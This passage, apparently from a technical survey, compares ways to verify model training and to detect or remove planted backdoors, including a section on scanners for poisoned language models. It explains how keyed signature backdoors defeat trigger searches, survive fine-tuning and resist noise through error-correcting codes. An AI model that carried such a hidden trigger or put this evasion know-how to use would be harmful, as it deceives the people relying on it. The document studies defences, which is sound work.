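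Most recent progress has been on LoRA fine-tuning, which changes few weights. Liao and colleagues produced proofs for single LoRA steps, including the calculation of the updates, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs and combines them into one certificate for a whole run. This result is hard to judge because, as Xia and colleagues note, the paper doesn't give the model's size.

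*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how well a finished model scores on test data. It also reports the speed of Kaizen, an earlier system that proves training steps for an image network.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training steps | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA steps on one example each | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per step, plus 3 to 9 for commitments |
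| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA steps and the choice of examples | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on test data | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test |

These times come from different hardware and settings, so they show only rough magnitudes. Liang and colleagues' figures also leave out some of the operations that a complete proof would need.

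The proof and commitments took 803 seconds per step for the slowest of Liao and colleagues' models. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take one processor 93 days, compared with less than an hour for the fine-tuning itself. The provider could finish the training first and then prove many steps at once on different machines, which would take less time but cost just as much. The client has little work to do, since checking the proof of a step took less than four seconds.

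Proving full training is even less practical. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 90,000 steps, the length of one of Jia and colleagues' image runs, would take more than two and a half years. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same factor applied to training a 13-billion-weight model from scratch, the proof would take the eight-processor server almost 130 years.

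Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by having the provider prove the model's test score instead of its training. The provider commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test data, so it can't tune the model to the test, and the proof prevents it from lying about the score. But this is still an ordinary test on held-out data, so a backdoored model can pass it as well as a clean one.

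A client that receives a proof of training must also check that the weights it uses are the ones the proof covers. The proof covers a version of training that uses whole numbers and simplified functions, so its results differ slightly from those of ordinary training. Akgül and colleagues found that these simplifications raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. If the provider trained the model normally and delivered those weights instead, the proof would not apply to them.

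### Attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected environment that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and sign a statement about which program they started. This statement is called an attestation. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, the protection covers the main Intel processor, the eight Nvidia processors and the connections between them. A client could use it like this:

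1. The client packages its operating system, training program and libraries, and computes a fingerprint of the package.
2. The provider starts the package on its server. The Intel processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The Nvidia processors sign a report on their own state.
4. The client checks the signatures and compares the measured fingerprint with its own. If they match, it sends the data over an encrypted connection that only the measured program can read.
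5. After training, the program encrypts the weights and sends them to the client, so the provider has no opportunity to replace them.

The processors encrypt the program's memory with keys that the provider doesn't have, and they detect attempts to alter that memory. The client therefore doesn't need a second provider or identical results from different machines. The client's data also stay secret, whereas RTTD sends them to several companies.

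| Model and number format | Ordinary step (seconds) | Protected step (seconds) | Slowdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13 |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24 |
| About 43 billion weights, only some active at a time | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11 |

The 13% slowdown comes entirely from encrypting traffic between processors. It would extend the 47-day job to 53 days. Attestation therefore adds far less overhead than the other methods that cover a whole run.

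Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells protected computing. They measured only speed, assumed the hardware was secure, and did not time the attestation itself. They also used a single server, but larger models need many. On this hardware, the protection blocks the fast direct transfers that multi-server clusters normally use, so the slowdown for larger models is likely to be greater.

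The attestation covers the software that the processor loaded at launch. If that software then downloads and runs another script, the signed measurement doesn't include the script, so the client should build a package that runs no outside code. Akgül and colleagues object that protected hardware alone can't show which data the provider used. The measured program could address this by computing a fingerprint of the dataset and training only if it matches the client's.

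Attestation also requires trust in the chip makers. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on protected processors, which is a concern here because the provider has physical access to the machines. A client that can afford two runs could order them from providers that use different manufacturers' processors and compare the results.

### Random coins and bought expertise

A method that confirms the provider followed the program exactly can still miss tampered random numbers unless it also fixes their source.

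| Method | Does it cover the random coins? |
|---|---|
| RTTD | Starting weights only if the client supplies them; order of the examples only if a doctored order produces an unusual update |
| Transcripts | Yes, if the provider commits to a seed before training and can't choose it alone |
| Recomputation with a referee | Yes, if the client chooses the seed that all the providers use |
| Cryptographic proofs | Only if the proven equations include the random draws |
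| Attestation | Yes, if the measured program gets its seed from the client or another source that the provider can't influence |

RTTD's protection depends heavily on who draws the starting weights. If the client lets the primary server draw them, the server can hide a secret direction in a layer that training never changes. The other servers receive this layer as part of their starting point, train honestly and return matching results. Jia and colleagues found that a backdoor planted before a repeated part of training did not make honest servers look malicious. This is correct, since those servers did nothing wrong, but it also means the comparison doesn't reveal the earlier backdoor.

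A proof that covers only the calculations within each training step would still be valid if the trainer had chosen the sequence of examples to plant a backdoor. Jia and colleagues argue that ordering clean examples to plant a backdoor would produce an unusual update, but none of the attacks they tested on image classifiers used this method. Choi and colleagues have the trainer commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order, so that it can't pick a convenient seed afterwards. Akgül and colleagues include the choice of examples in the proof and start training from public weights.

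Like reproducible builds, these methods don't expose a backdoor in a program that Snoogle wrote for the bank, but they can help if Snoogle wants to keep its program secret. Snoogle could show the program to an independent reviewer, and an attestation would prove to the bank that the reviewed version trained the model. For secret data, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the hidden data and get answers with proof that they are correct. For example, the bank's auditor could ask how many loan records have a requested amount ending in 137, but would have to suspect that pattern first.

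## Detecting or removing a backdoor after delivery

A client has to arrange most checks on a training run before the run starts. Once a bank has Snoogle's finished classifier, it can only examine the classifier, change it or control its inputs. A user who can't control training has to rely on these measures against a keyed backdoor. The proofs of undetectability rule out reliable tests for certain backdoors, but a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether it is there.

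### Reconstructing the trigger

Many detectors try to work out what the trigger would look like if there were one. Neural Cleanse does this in three steps:

1. For each class, it uses gradient descent to search for a single pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class.
2. It measures each pattern by adding up the changes to the pixels.
3. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

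A patch the size of the yellow sticker is enough to make a traffic-sign classifier with the sticker backdoor misread most signs as speed limits, while a pattern that does the same to a classifier without a backdoor has to cover much of the picture.

The method assumes that a single pattern activates the backdoor on many images, that this pattern is unusually small, and that gradient descent can find it. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the method works well on patches but can miss triggers that spread over the whole image. Two later detectors try to find the triggers it misses. FeatureRE searches for a pattern in the network's internal activations, and UNICORN searches the pixels and activations together.

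Searching for inputs that trigger a backdoor fails when the trigger is a valid digital signature. A signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as random noise, so the classifier's output doesn't change as the search gets closer to a valid one, and gradient descent has no signal to guide it. The proof covers every other efficient search too, because finding a triggered input would mean forging a signature.

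Sparse Backdoor, which hides a secret direction in the weights, is an easier target. Its trigger is a fixed pattern, and gradient descent can find such patterns, since that is how the attacker makes them. The paper tested the three detectors on ten backdoored models for each of its nine combinations of network and dataset, and on the same number of clean models with added noise. Adding up the results gives these totals:

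| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Clean models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

FeatureRE flagged almost every small convolutional network, with or without a backdoor, and none of the others. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing.

The paper reports a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12 for the test, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing is supposed to score 0. The advantage is the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models that a detector flags. Because the difference is absolute, chance differences in either direction raise the average score. A detector that tossed a coin for each of ten backdoored and ten clean models would score about 0.18 on average.

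UNICORN may have some ability to tell backdoored models from clean ones. If its 180 verdicts were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 28 to 15 only about one time in 40. But the signal is too weak to be useful, because if one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 54 of the models UNICORN flagged would have one.

None of the three detectors was designed for this attack. The paper argues that a detector designed for it would also fail, because the proof covers every efficient test. But the proof gives no guarantee for a network of a fixed size, so a detector that looks for a sparse direction in the last layers would still be worth testing.

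Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network has already learned. They report that Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 pairs of classes. However, they counted a backdoor as detected only if Neural Cleanse named the right class in at least half of the runs, so it may have named the right class in some runs.

### Scanners for language models

A detector can't try every phrase that might trigger a backdoor in a language model. A scanner that Microsoft researchers described in February 2026 instead gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, because models that learn a backdoor through fine-tuning tend to memorise some of the poisoned examples. The scanner then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output.

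The backdoors in Microsoft's tests came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples and responded to fixed triggers. None required a secret key, so anyone who learned the trigger could use it. This scanner would find nothing to extract from a backdoor that checks for a signature, because the attacker adds the check without training the model on any triggered examples. The scanner would have the same problem with the cryptographic modules that Draguns and colleagues built into transformers.

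Such scanners suit a different user, who controls the training but has to use text from the web, because the known backdoors from poisoned text have no keys. But an attacker who knows about scanners can choose a more complicated trigger, like the ten-string triggers that usually defeated Kaneko's search.

### Further training

Extra training on clean data may not disrupt a backdoor that the client can't find. As with the inactive neurons in a downloaded image model, training doesn't change a weight if its derivative is zero, meaning that small changes to the weight don't affect the error.

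Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training because training never alters the weights inside the signature check. On an input without a valid signature, the check produces a negative number, which a final ReLU unit turns into zero. Small changes to the weights leave the result at zero, so their derivatives are zero. Only inputs with valid signatures would produce nonzero derivatives, and the client can't make any.

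They also prove a more general result. An attacker can convert any network N into a network N′ that gives the same answers and that gradient descent can't change at all. N′ contains three copies of N, whose outputs v₁, v₂ and v₃ are each 0 or 1, and a final unit that outputs 1 if

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing a single weight in one copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. Changing any one of the final unit's numbers by less than 3/2 doesn't affect the vote either. The derivative with respect to every weight in the network is therefore zero. N′ is about three times as large as N and one layer deeper.

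A client would probably notice this version, since the network contains three identical copies and further training has no effect on it. A signature check beside an ordinary network is less conspicuous, because the rest of the network still learns. Ngo and colleagues similarly say that fine-tuning can't degrade their watermark, because the check doesn't depend on the model's weights.

The proof covers only training that changes weights in response to the model's answers. It doesn't cover weight decay, which many training programs use to shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, a weight that training otherwise ignores shrinks by about 5% in 10,000 steps. An attacker could probably design the check to tolerate this shrinkage. The proof also doesn't cover random changes to many weights at once, which could alter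 two of the three copies.

In a model that uses random Fourier features, the client can't remove the backdoor by retraining only the output weights, because the trigger works with any output weights. Nobody has proved whether the backdoor could survive if the client also trained the first layer.

The effects of further training on Sparse Backdoor varied widely. The experimenters trained the fully connected layers for 20 passes over about 390 to 730 clean images.

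| Dataset and network | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Neither the network nor the dataset alone predicts the result. The small convolutional network kept its backdoor on two datasets and almost lost it on the third. A client also can't tell from accuracy on clean images whether the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR-10, one pass raised that network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% it had before the attack, but the backdoor still worked almost every time.

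These runs were short, used little data, and adjusted the fully connected layers. Replacing those layers would have removed this backdoor completely.

### Pruning, clipping and noise in the weights

Eggen and colleagues tested several other ways of changing a finished model. Pruning deletes parts of the network that do little on clean data, because they may contain a backdoor. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights. Another method adds a random number to every weight. They made each change as strong as they could without reducing accuracy on clean inputs by more than 5%.

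The attack still succeeded on more than half of the triggered images in 46 of the 48 tests. Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. However, their triggers also work on some clean networks, so only the difference in success rate between the backdoored and clean networks can be attributed to the planted change. The table compares five of the 16 pairs, all from medical images.

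| Network and classes | Clean model (%) | Backdoored (%) | After pruning (%) | After clipping (%) | After noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 89 |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 | 92 | 93 |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 66 | 54 | 55 |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 99 | 35 | 68 |
| ViT, lymphocyte to monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 | 78 | 71 |

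The backdoor from basophils to eosinophils, two types of white blood cell, clearly survived. But clipping removed almost nine-tenths of the backdoor's added effect in the third and fourth rows. Pruning made the attack in the fourth row stronger, so a client would not know which method to choose.

They also fine-tuned the models for five passes and report that the attack still worked. They concede that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it continues long enough, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. That claim is reasonable for their backdoor, but a signature check whose derivatives are all zero would survive any number of passes.

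Pruning might work better on such a check. Its final unit outputs zero on every input the client has, so deleting that unit disables the backdoor without changing ordinary answers. The attacker could respond by having the unit output a constant 1 when there is no valid signature. The client could then replace with a constant any unit whose output never varies, and the attacker would have to mix the unit's output with an ordinary signal. Obfuscating the whole network might prevent this kind of pruning. Nobody seems to have tested these measures against each other, but a client who can edit the model can defeat a plain signature circuit.

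### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

Distillation means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their signature watermark doesn't survive distillation. This is a weakness for an owner whose model has been stolen, but it also means that a client of a dishonest provider can use distillation as a defence.

Suppose the bank runs Snoogle's classifier on 100,000 of its old applications and trains its own classifier on the decisions. If none of the applications contains a valid signature, every decision is the same as it would have been without the signature check. The bank's classifier is therefore exactly the one it would have got by training on the clean version's decisions, so it can't contain the verification key.

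For distillation, the bank has to choose the applications itself, because Snoogle could include signed ones in any list it supplied. The bank also has to control the code, starting weights, randomness and machine used for the new training run, so distillation is itself a form of trusted training.

A bank that knows which of its past borrowers repaid could train on those outcomes and ignore Snoogle's decisions. Distillation is more useful to a client that has many examples without reliable labels, or that wants the provider's expertise. It may also avoid the risk that the expert who writes the training program uses it to plant a backdoor, because the bank doesn't run Snoogle's program in its own systems. The bank can still benefit from a method it doesn't understand, to the extent that the method shows in the model's answers. The student model may be somewhat less accurate than the teacher.

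Distillation is still vulnerable because Snoogle now supplies the labels. If its classifier also approves every ordinary application for an amount ending in 137, the student will learn to do the same. Distillation thus replaces the risk of a tampered model with the risk of poisoned data. This still helps against keyed backdoors, since poisoned data probably can't teach a model to check signatures.

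Distilling a language model requires more caution, because the teacher's traits can pass to the student through answers that look harmless. The student should at least start from different initial weights than the teacher, though this doesn't always prevent the transfer. Neither Eggen and colleagues nor *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tested distillation on their image backdoors.

### Adding noise to the input

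A user can also leave the model alone and change what it receives. In randomised smoothing, the user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for a model h whose answers lie between −1 and +1. If h̃(x) is the average of h(x + t), where every entry of the noise t has standard deviation σ, then

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖.

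The constant e√2 is about 3.84, so with σ = 10, a trigger of length 1 can move the averaged answer by at most 0.38. That isn't enough to turn a clear refusal into a clear approval. This guarantee holds for any h, even one that Snoogle designed to defeat it.

To estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, the bank needs about 1,060 runs per application. That is feasible for a small loan classifier but would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

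Adding noise can also make the model less accurate. Suppose the correct answer changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Goldwasser and colleagues show that smoothing then increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d for inputs with d entries. The user therefore needs σ to be large compared with the trigger but small enough to leave the model useful.

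For image triggers, these two demands conflict. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 brightness values. If these run from 0 to 1, a Sparse Backdoor trigger that changes each by 24/255 has a length of about 5.2. Guaranteeing that the trigger moves the average by no more than 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 20, which is 20 times the range from black to white and would leave nothing of the picture. Weaker noise might still disrupt the trigger in practice, and the client can measure how much it lowers accuracy, but the theorem then offers no useful guarantee.

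Noise damages random Fourier features even more. Averaging over it multiplies each feature by about e^(−2π²σ²d). For an input with d = 100 entries and σ = 0.1, every feature shrinks by a factor of several hundred million. The trigger in this construction is more than 2 units long, so neutralising the backdoor would take far stronger noise, which would also wipe out the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

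Noise works best against a signature in the lowest-order bits. If the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, all 512 bits of a 64-byte signature stay intact in only about 0.6% of runs, so the planted answer hardly affects the average.

An attacker who expects the noise can store the signature with an error-correcting code, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out. In the simplest code, the attacker writes every bit five times and the circuit takes the majority. The signature then survives about 99.5% of the runs but takes up 2,560 bits. The attacker also has to sign something that the noise leaves intact, such as a short text stored with the same code. Someone with one triggered image can then copy the signed text to another, which is also a weakness of Ngo and colleagues' image attack.

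Snoogle can counter stronger noise with a larger trigger. The bank gains a little by choosing σ after delivery and keeping it secret, but Snoogle can plan for the strongest noise that the bank could use without ruining the classifier's accuracy. Smoothing therefore protects a user who has another reason to believe that triggers are small, for instance because a clerk would notice a large change to an application.

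Rounding is a similar measure that takes less work. If the bank sets the lowest-order bits of every scanned payslip to zero before classifying it, nobody can hide a signature in those bits. Snoogle would have to use the bits that the bank keeps, where changes are easier to see.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Smoothing fails when the trigger is large, because the noisy copies still resemble the triggered input. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model on inputs unrelated to the one being evaluated. They use random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets a user compute the value at any point from the values at random points.

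Arithmetic modulo 101, where every result is the remainder after division by 101, shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer is

f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ (mod 101),

and a model h gives this answer on 99% of inputs but returns 0 on the triggered input x = (10, 20), where the correct answer is 29. To get the right answer anyway, the user:

1. draws a random input r, such as (40, 7)
2. asks the model for h(r), which is 54
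3. asks for h(x + r), the answer for (50, 27), which is 83
4. subtracts to get 83 − 54 = 29.

This works because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for any linear function without a constant term. Each of the two queries, taken on its own, is a uniformly random input regardless of x, so neither preserves the trigger. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over five attempts is then wrong less than once in 10,000 times, even for inputs that the model always gets wrong when queried directly.

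The user doesn't need to read the model's weights and never learns whether it had a backdoor. The key is useless because Snoogle has to fix the model's behaviour before the user draws r. As with training, the random numbers must come from a source Snoogle can't influence.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for two ways of mitigating backdoors. Local mitigation corrects the answer for one input at a time, with high probability, if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers. Global mitigation takes more computation but removes all backdoors at once. It requires the correct answers to be close to a Fourier-heavy function, which roughly means one that correlates strongly with simple yes-or-no patterns, such as whether an even number of certain inputs are 1.

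These conditions depend only on the task, so an attacker can't break them by designing a cleverer backdoor. But most tasks people use neural networks for don't meet them. For example, adding two photographs of animals doesn't produce a photograph of a third animal, and nobody knows a formula for recovering one picture's label from the labels of random other pictures.

If creditworthiness were close to a linear score, the bank could use the method, but it could also fit the score to its own records on an office computer. The global method is more likely to be useful, because no one knows an efficient way to learn some of these yes-or-no patterns from noisy random examples, but they are easy to find with a model that answers chosen questions. A user could then get help from a provider it doesn't trust.

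### Which tasks allow a defence

Christiano and colleagues (2024) asked when any defence against backdoors can exist. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) summarises their analysis as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a function's answer on a trigger, and the defender has to recognise that trigger when it arrives. The attacker can't choose the trigger, because it is drawn at random from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

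If the defender has unlimited computing power, a defence exists exactly when the class of functions can be learned from examples. The VC dimension measures this learnability. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that approve every loan below some limit and refuse the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because they can approve or refuse any single amount but can never approve the larger of two amounts and refuse the smaller.

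The limits are stricter for defences that must run efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes practically every program that runs quickly. This rules out an efficient universal backdoor scanner for neural networks. Narrower classes can still be defendable. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and small decision trees are a natural example where defending is easier than learning. Lenders do use decision trees, but these guarantees wouldn't cover a backdoor planted by Snoogle, because Snoogle would choose its own trigger and this game doesn't allow that.

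Głuch and colleagues fix the task instead and let the attacker choose the inputs. They prove that every learning task allows at least one of the following:

- A watermark: the maker of a model can produce questions that look like ordinary inputs but that a weaker opponent who holds the model can't answer correctly.
- An adversarial defence: someone can train a model that either answers an attacker's questions with few errors or recognises that they are an attack, and that raises no alarm on ordinary inputs.
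- A transferable attack: an attacker can produce questions that look ordinary and fool every defender with limited resources, whatever model the defender uses.

The definition of a watermark also requires that someone with as much computing power as the maker could train a model from scratch that answers the questions correctly. This prevents the owner from accusing people who trained their models independently. But a user with that much computing power can always escape the watermark by retraining, so it is unremovable only for users who lack the computing power to train the model.

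The other two cases, a defence and a transferable attack, also bear on trusted training. A defence is defined as a procedure in which the defender trains the model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model Snoogle has already delivered can be repaired. A transferable attack would fool the bank's classifier even if the bank had controlled every input to its training. Głuch and colleagues build a task with this property using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They also show that such attacks can exist only for tasks complex enough to yield a cryptographic tool. For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists against attackers with any amount of computing power.

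As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if the attacker can perform T operations, the defender can build a defence with about T² operations, provided that one exists. One modern processor can perform a trillion operations in a fraction of a second, but the square of a trillion is 10²⁴, which would take the eight-processor server that Asad and Grunseid tested about six years.

### Attacks and defences side by side

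The table compares the main defences against four backdoors. "Untested" means the attack's designers report neither a proof nor an experiment for that defence. The proofs that a defence fails rely on cryptographic or similar hardness assumptions. The entries for distillation and removal assume that the user runs the defence on trusted machines with untampered random numbers.

| Defence | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Sparse Backdoor | Strengthened learned direction |
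|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the trigger | Proved to fail | Proved to fail | Tested: close to guessing | Tested: Neural Cleanse failed |
| Inspecting the weights | Works if the circuit is in plain view | Proved to fail | Proved to fail for very wide layers, compared with a noisy clean model | Conjectured to fail |
| Fine-tuning | Proved to fail | Proved to fail if only the output weights change; otherwise open | Tested: mixed | Tested: five passes failed |
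| Pruning | Untested; should disable a plain circuit | Untested | Untested | Tested: mostly failed |
| Distillation into a fresh model | Proved to work | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Smoothing the input | Proved to work if the trigger is small compared with the noise; fails against larger, error-corrected triggers | Fails, because the noise also erases the honest answers | Untested; the guarantee needs too much noise | Untested |
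| Removal without detection | Proved to work for linear, polynomial and Fourier-heavy tasks | Proved to work for the same tasks | No guarantee for image tasks | No guarantee for image tasks |
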